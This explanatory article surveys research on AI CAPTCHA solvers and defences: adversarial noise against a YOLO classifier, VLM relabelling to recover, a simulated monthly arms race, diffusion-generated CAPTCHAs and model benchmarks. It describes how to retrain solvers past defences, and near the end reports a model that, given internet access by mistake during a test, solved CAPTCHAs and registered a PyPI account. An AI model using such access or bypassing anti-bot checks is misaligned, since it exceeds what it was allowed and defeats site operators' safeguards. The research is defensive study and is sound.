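A solver can combine a small, fast image classifier with a vision-language model (VLM), which is slower but recognises more kinds of object. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci tested such a solver when the CAPTCHA operator adds noise aimed at the classifier. The VLM still recognises most of the noisy pictures, so the solver can use the VLM's answers as labels to retrain the classifier. They also simulated a year in which the operator computes new noise every month.

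The classifier is a published network from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. It sorts single squares of an image grid into 13 classes, such as buses and crosswalks. The VLM is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL, and its weights are also public. It picks a class for each square from a numbered list.

### Why the noise hardly affected the VLM

The simulated operator ran PGD, which repeats the sign step from a random start, against the classifier. With an epsilon of 4/255 and ten steps of 1/255, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 0%. The same noise lowered the VLM's accuracy only from 78.7% to 75.0%.

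Salman and Bicakci attribute the difference to gradients that point in different directions. The effect is easiest to calculate for a single sign step. Write g for the classifier's gradient and h for the VLM's. Under the linear approximation, noise computed on the classifier changes the VLM's loss by

ε · (h₁ · sign(g₁) + h₂ · sign(g₂) + … + hₙ · sign(gₙ))

The noise at a pixel raises the VLM's loss if the pixel's two gradients have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. If all components of h are equally large and the signs agree for a share q of the pixels, the noise has 2q − 1 times the effect of noise computed on the VLM itself. At 50% agreement the contributions cancel, and at 55% the noise has a tenth of its full effect.

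These two models have little in common that would make their gradient signs agree. The classifier learned from about 14,000 CAPTCHA pictures, and the VLM from pictures and text from across the internet. Ilyas and colleagues argue that noise transfers because networks learn the same fragile features from similar photographs. If so, these two models should share few of those features. The result also fits earlier tests across architectures, where I-FGSM noise from ResNet50 rarely made a vision transformer misclassify images.

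### Retraining with the VLM's labels

Salman and Bicakci compared the VLM's labels with the true labels, which stand in for those of a much stronger and more expensive VLM. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after retraining.

| Noisy pictures used | Noisy test, VLM labels | Noisy test, true labels | Clean test, VLM labels | Clean test, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
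| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% | 72.1% | 80.4% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 77.7% |

Most of the recovery came from the first 1,800 pictures, which a solver would see in about 200 nine-square grids. After retraining on all 10,790 pictures, the solver's accuracy on clean pictures was about 10 percentage points below its original level with VLM labels and 5 points below with true labels.

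DeepCAPTCHA's retrained networks had recovered much less, but its noise was stronger, and each round of retraining added only about two noisy pictures per class. Salman and Bicakci's largest training set had about 900 per class.

The test also favours the solver. The noise in the test pictures was computed on the original classifier, so the 65.0% does not measure resistance to noise computed on the retrained one. The training set included the clean version of every noisy picture. A real site would not serve those clean versions, so the solver's owner would have to use other clean pictures.

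The retrained classifier is still less accurate than the VLM, which labels 75.0% of the noisy squares correctly without any retraining. The owner retrains the classifier for speed, because it takes 4 milliseconds per square while the VLM takes 225, or about two seconds for a nine-square grid. The solver therefore still works when an operator defeats the classifier completely, but it takes about two seconds longer per grid and loses some accuracy.

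### Twelve months of new noise

In the longer simulation, the operator retrains a surrogate alongside the solver and uses it to compute new noise each month. The operator has the published classifier, the training pictures and the training procedure, but not the VLM's labels. The VLM labels about 70% of the noisy training pictures correctly. Two of the four simulated solvers also train on the pictures in an order the operator does not know.

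The accuracies in the table are averages over the 12 months. Gradient alignment compares the solver with the surrogate in the last month.

| Labels | Training order | Accuracy on new noise before retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Known to the operator | 28.4% | 60.1% | 0.42 |
| True | Unknown | 52.9% | 64.2% | 0.07 |
| VLM | Known to the operator | 58.2% | 62.3% | 0.02 |
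| VLM | Unknown | 58.9% | 62.3% | – |

The order matters because a network updates its weights after each batch of pictures, so a different order produces different weights. The solver with true labels and a known order is nearly a copy of the surrogate, so the noise works well against it. Changing only the order raised the solver's accuracy on new noise by 24.5 percentage points.

Gradient alignment here is apparently the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients. If all the components were equally large, the cosine would equal the 2q − 1 from the earlier calculation, and alignments of 0.42, 0.07 and 0.02 would mean that the signs agree for 71%, 53.5% and 51% of the pixels. The VLM's mistakes did not weaken the solver because they moved its weights away from the surrogate's at least as effectively as an unknown order did. True labels still gave an advantage of about 2 to 6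 points on clean pictures.

The yearly averages may overstate the operator's success against the solvers with VLM labels. Every solver builds on the published classifier, which the operator can attack directly. If the first month's noise reduced accuracy to about zero, as in the single-round test, these two solvers averaged about 64% over the other eleven months. That is no lower than their accuracy after retraining, so the later noise would have had little effect on them.

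The solver can also pass a square to the VLM when the classifier is unsure. This raised accuracy on new noise by 11 to 13 points, to 70.2% for the solver with VLM labels and a known order. All of these figures are for single squares. They don't translate directly into pass rates for whole challenges, because a solver has to judge every square in a grid but only needs to decide whether each one contains the requested object.

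### What a stronger operator could try

Salman and Bicakci conclude that the operator can disrupt the solver each month but cannot stop it from recovering. That conclusion holds for the operator they simulated, who never attacks the VLM and never raises epsilon above 4/255.

An epsilon of 4/255 is small for a CAPTCHA, where noise may be visible. Larger noise may also get around the protection that an unknown training order provides. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Crawford and colleagues, noise at 8/255 depended far less on quirks of the attacked network than noise at 3/255. The networks differed only in random seed, much as a solver with an unknown training order differs from the surrogate. However, those networks had no adversarial training, and a solver's owner could respond to larger noise by training on it.

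The operator also used only one surrogate at a time. In *A blessing in disguise*, noise computed against several recognisers at once transferred better. An operator could train several surrogates with different orders and deliberately wrong labels, then look for noise that misleads all of them.

An attack on the VLM would hurt the solver most, because the recovery depends on the VLM's labels. If noise misled both models, the VLM would mislabel the pictures and retraining would teach the classifier the wrong answers. The VLM's weights are public, so an operator who guessed which model the solver used could compute noise against it directly. The 75.0% was measured with noise aimed at a different model, so it is weak evidence of how well the VLM would withstand such an attack.

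Noise designed for multimodal models can work against them. Zhang and colleagues list two methods from 2026, ReasonBreak and GeoShield, that add pixel noise to private photographs before their owners upload them. They class both as black-box, which means that the developers computed the noise on surrogate models and tested it on multimodal models they could not inspect. This classification does not establish how often the methods succeed, or whether they would work with noise as small as 4/255 or on CAPTCHA squares.

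Visible changes can reduce a VLM's performance even when the attacker doesn't use a gradient. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* reports that the performance of Halligan, an earlier solver that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when researchers added distractions such as Gaussian noise and advertising banners.

### Generating the whole picture

An operator can also generate a misleading picture from scratch. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The operator supplies a class such as "goldfish", and a language model expands it into a sentence such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl". At each step, the gradients of three surrogate classifiers steer the picture towards a wrong classification. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture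 matches a text, helps keep the picture close to the sentence.

Du and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 99.4% against an unknown model. This is the highest of 20 results and comes from testing noise guided by ResNet152, SeResNeXt101 and MobileNetV2 against EfficientNet. The other 19 range from 95.4% to 99.3%, and all 20 average 97.7%. Every target was a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, not a VLM.

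The operator also needs the target model's answers while making the picture, because the published algorithm keeps changing the picture until the target misclassifies it. A CAPTCHA operator normally gets a solver's answer only after serving the challenge. Zhang and colleagues class the method as gray-box and the evidence for it as laboratory evidence.

With ResNet50 as the surrogate, between 95.7% and 100% of the pictures still misled the classifier after four preprocessing defences, including random resizing and a denoising network. But high success rates are ambiguous for generated pictures, because the steering may turn a goldfish into something that no longer looks like one. The classifier would then be right to reject the label, and people would fail the challenge too. Du and colleagues use CLIP to check that pictures match their descriptions, but report no test with people.

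Using CLIP may also make the pictures easier for a VLM to interpret. If CLIP still matches a picture to "a goldfish swims in the bowl", the picture has kept features that connect it to those words, and a VLM with a similar image encoder could use them.

The comparison with FGSM in the same paper is doubtful. When the researchers tried to make seven classifiers output the label "Gila monster", FGSM and its repeated version had exactly the same success rate on six of them. Two different attacks are unlikely to have equal success rates so often, so the table may contain an error.

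### Which tasks remained hard in 2025

Zhang and colleagues compare sixteen CAPTCHA designs, but researchers tested only two of them on multimodal models. IllusionCAPTCHA uses visual illusions, and Next-Gen CAPTCHAs uses spatial puzzles. Both change the task instead of adding noise to a recognition task.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, measured which tasks are hardest for models. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 378 CAPTCHAs of 18 types. The models solved an average of 42.3% on the first attempt with the original instructions and 43.4% with clearer ones.

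| Group | Tasks | Average success on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Eleven types, including recognising objects, selecting animals and following a path | Above 40% |
| Borderline | Clicking on a geometric figure | Up to about 30% |
| Hard | Counting dice, placing a dot, clicking icons in order, picking the largest area, selecting patches, matching a rotation | Below 20% |

A model that succeeds on 40% of attempts passes within three attempts 78% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The broken group includes the recognition tasks that adversarial noise is supposed to protect.

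The hard tasks mostly require exact positions or counts. GPT-5 often described the right procedure but gave the wrong answer. In one puzzle, it explained how to follow a coloured path to its end, then clicked more than 700 pixels away from it. In another, it gave the total of some dice as 92 when it was 69, probably because it misread or double-counted some. Two worked examples raised its success at matching rotations from 0% to 50%, but lowered its success at selecting patches from 30% to 0%. In the failed patch puzzles that Wang and colleagues examined, it described a picture from the worked examples instead of the one it had to solve.

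They then redesigned an easy task in which the user selects a picture of an animal. In the new version, the user has to click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to 0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from over 90% to 23.3%, and Qwen3-VL's from over 80% to 20%.

This drop is much larger than the one PGD noise caused in Salman and Bicakci's VLM, and the picture stays clear. However, the rates of 23.3% and 20% would fit a test of 30 pictures, where a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. A model that succeeds 23.3% of the time has a 55% chance of getting through within three attempts. Wang and colleagues argue that people will find the task natural, but they give no human success rates.

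Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 solves the broken types for less than 10 cents each and that human solvers cost 0.5 to 2 cents. An attacker may therefore find people cheaper even where a commercial VLM can solve the challenge.

### Reports from September 2026

The models in *COGNITION* are a generation or more behind those of late 2026. Newer models still get stuck on some CAPTCHAs, but they do not always fail them.

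Anthropic (2026) describes a security test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by mistake and tried to register an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the model could not solve a CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of one image test, in which the model had to find the shape that did not match the others and went over the same pictures so many times that the challenge expired.

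According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model read a text CAPTCHA correctly but spent more than two minutes at a time on pictures of nearly identical animals. The site rejected even correct answers because they came too late. The model then worked faster and passed. Anthropic confirms that the model registered the account.

The time limit therefore still hindered this model after it had learned to solve the pictures. An operator can set such a limit without knowing the solver's weights, and people usually need far less than two minutes. But the limit only helps against slow models, and the small classifier in Salman and Bicakci's solver takes 4 milliseconds per square.

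More deliberation can also make a solver less accurate. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on research in which an AI solver overruled a simple script's correct answer and lost 20 points. Weaker models followed their instructions and avoided this mistake.

Other models did better that month. Schneier cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. Some readers who tried the game in response needed help, and one could not get past the fourth level.
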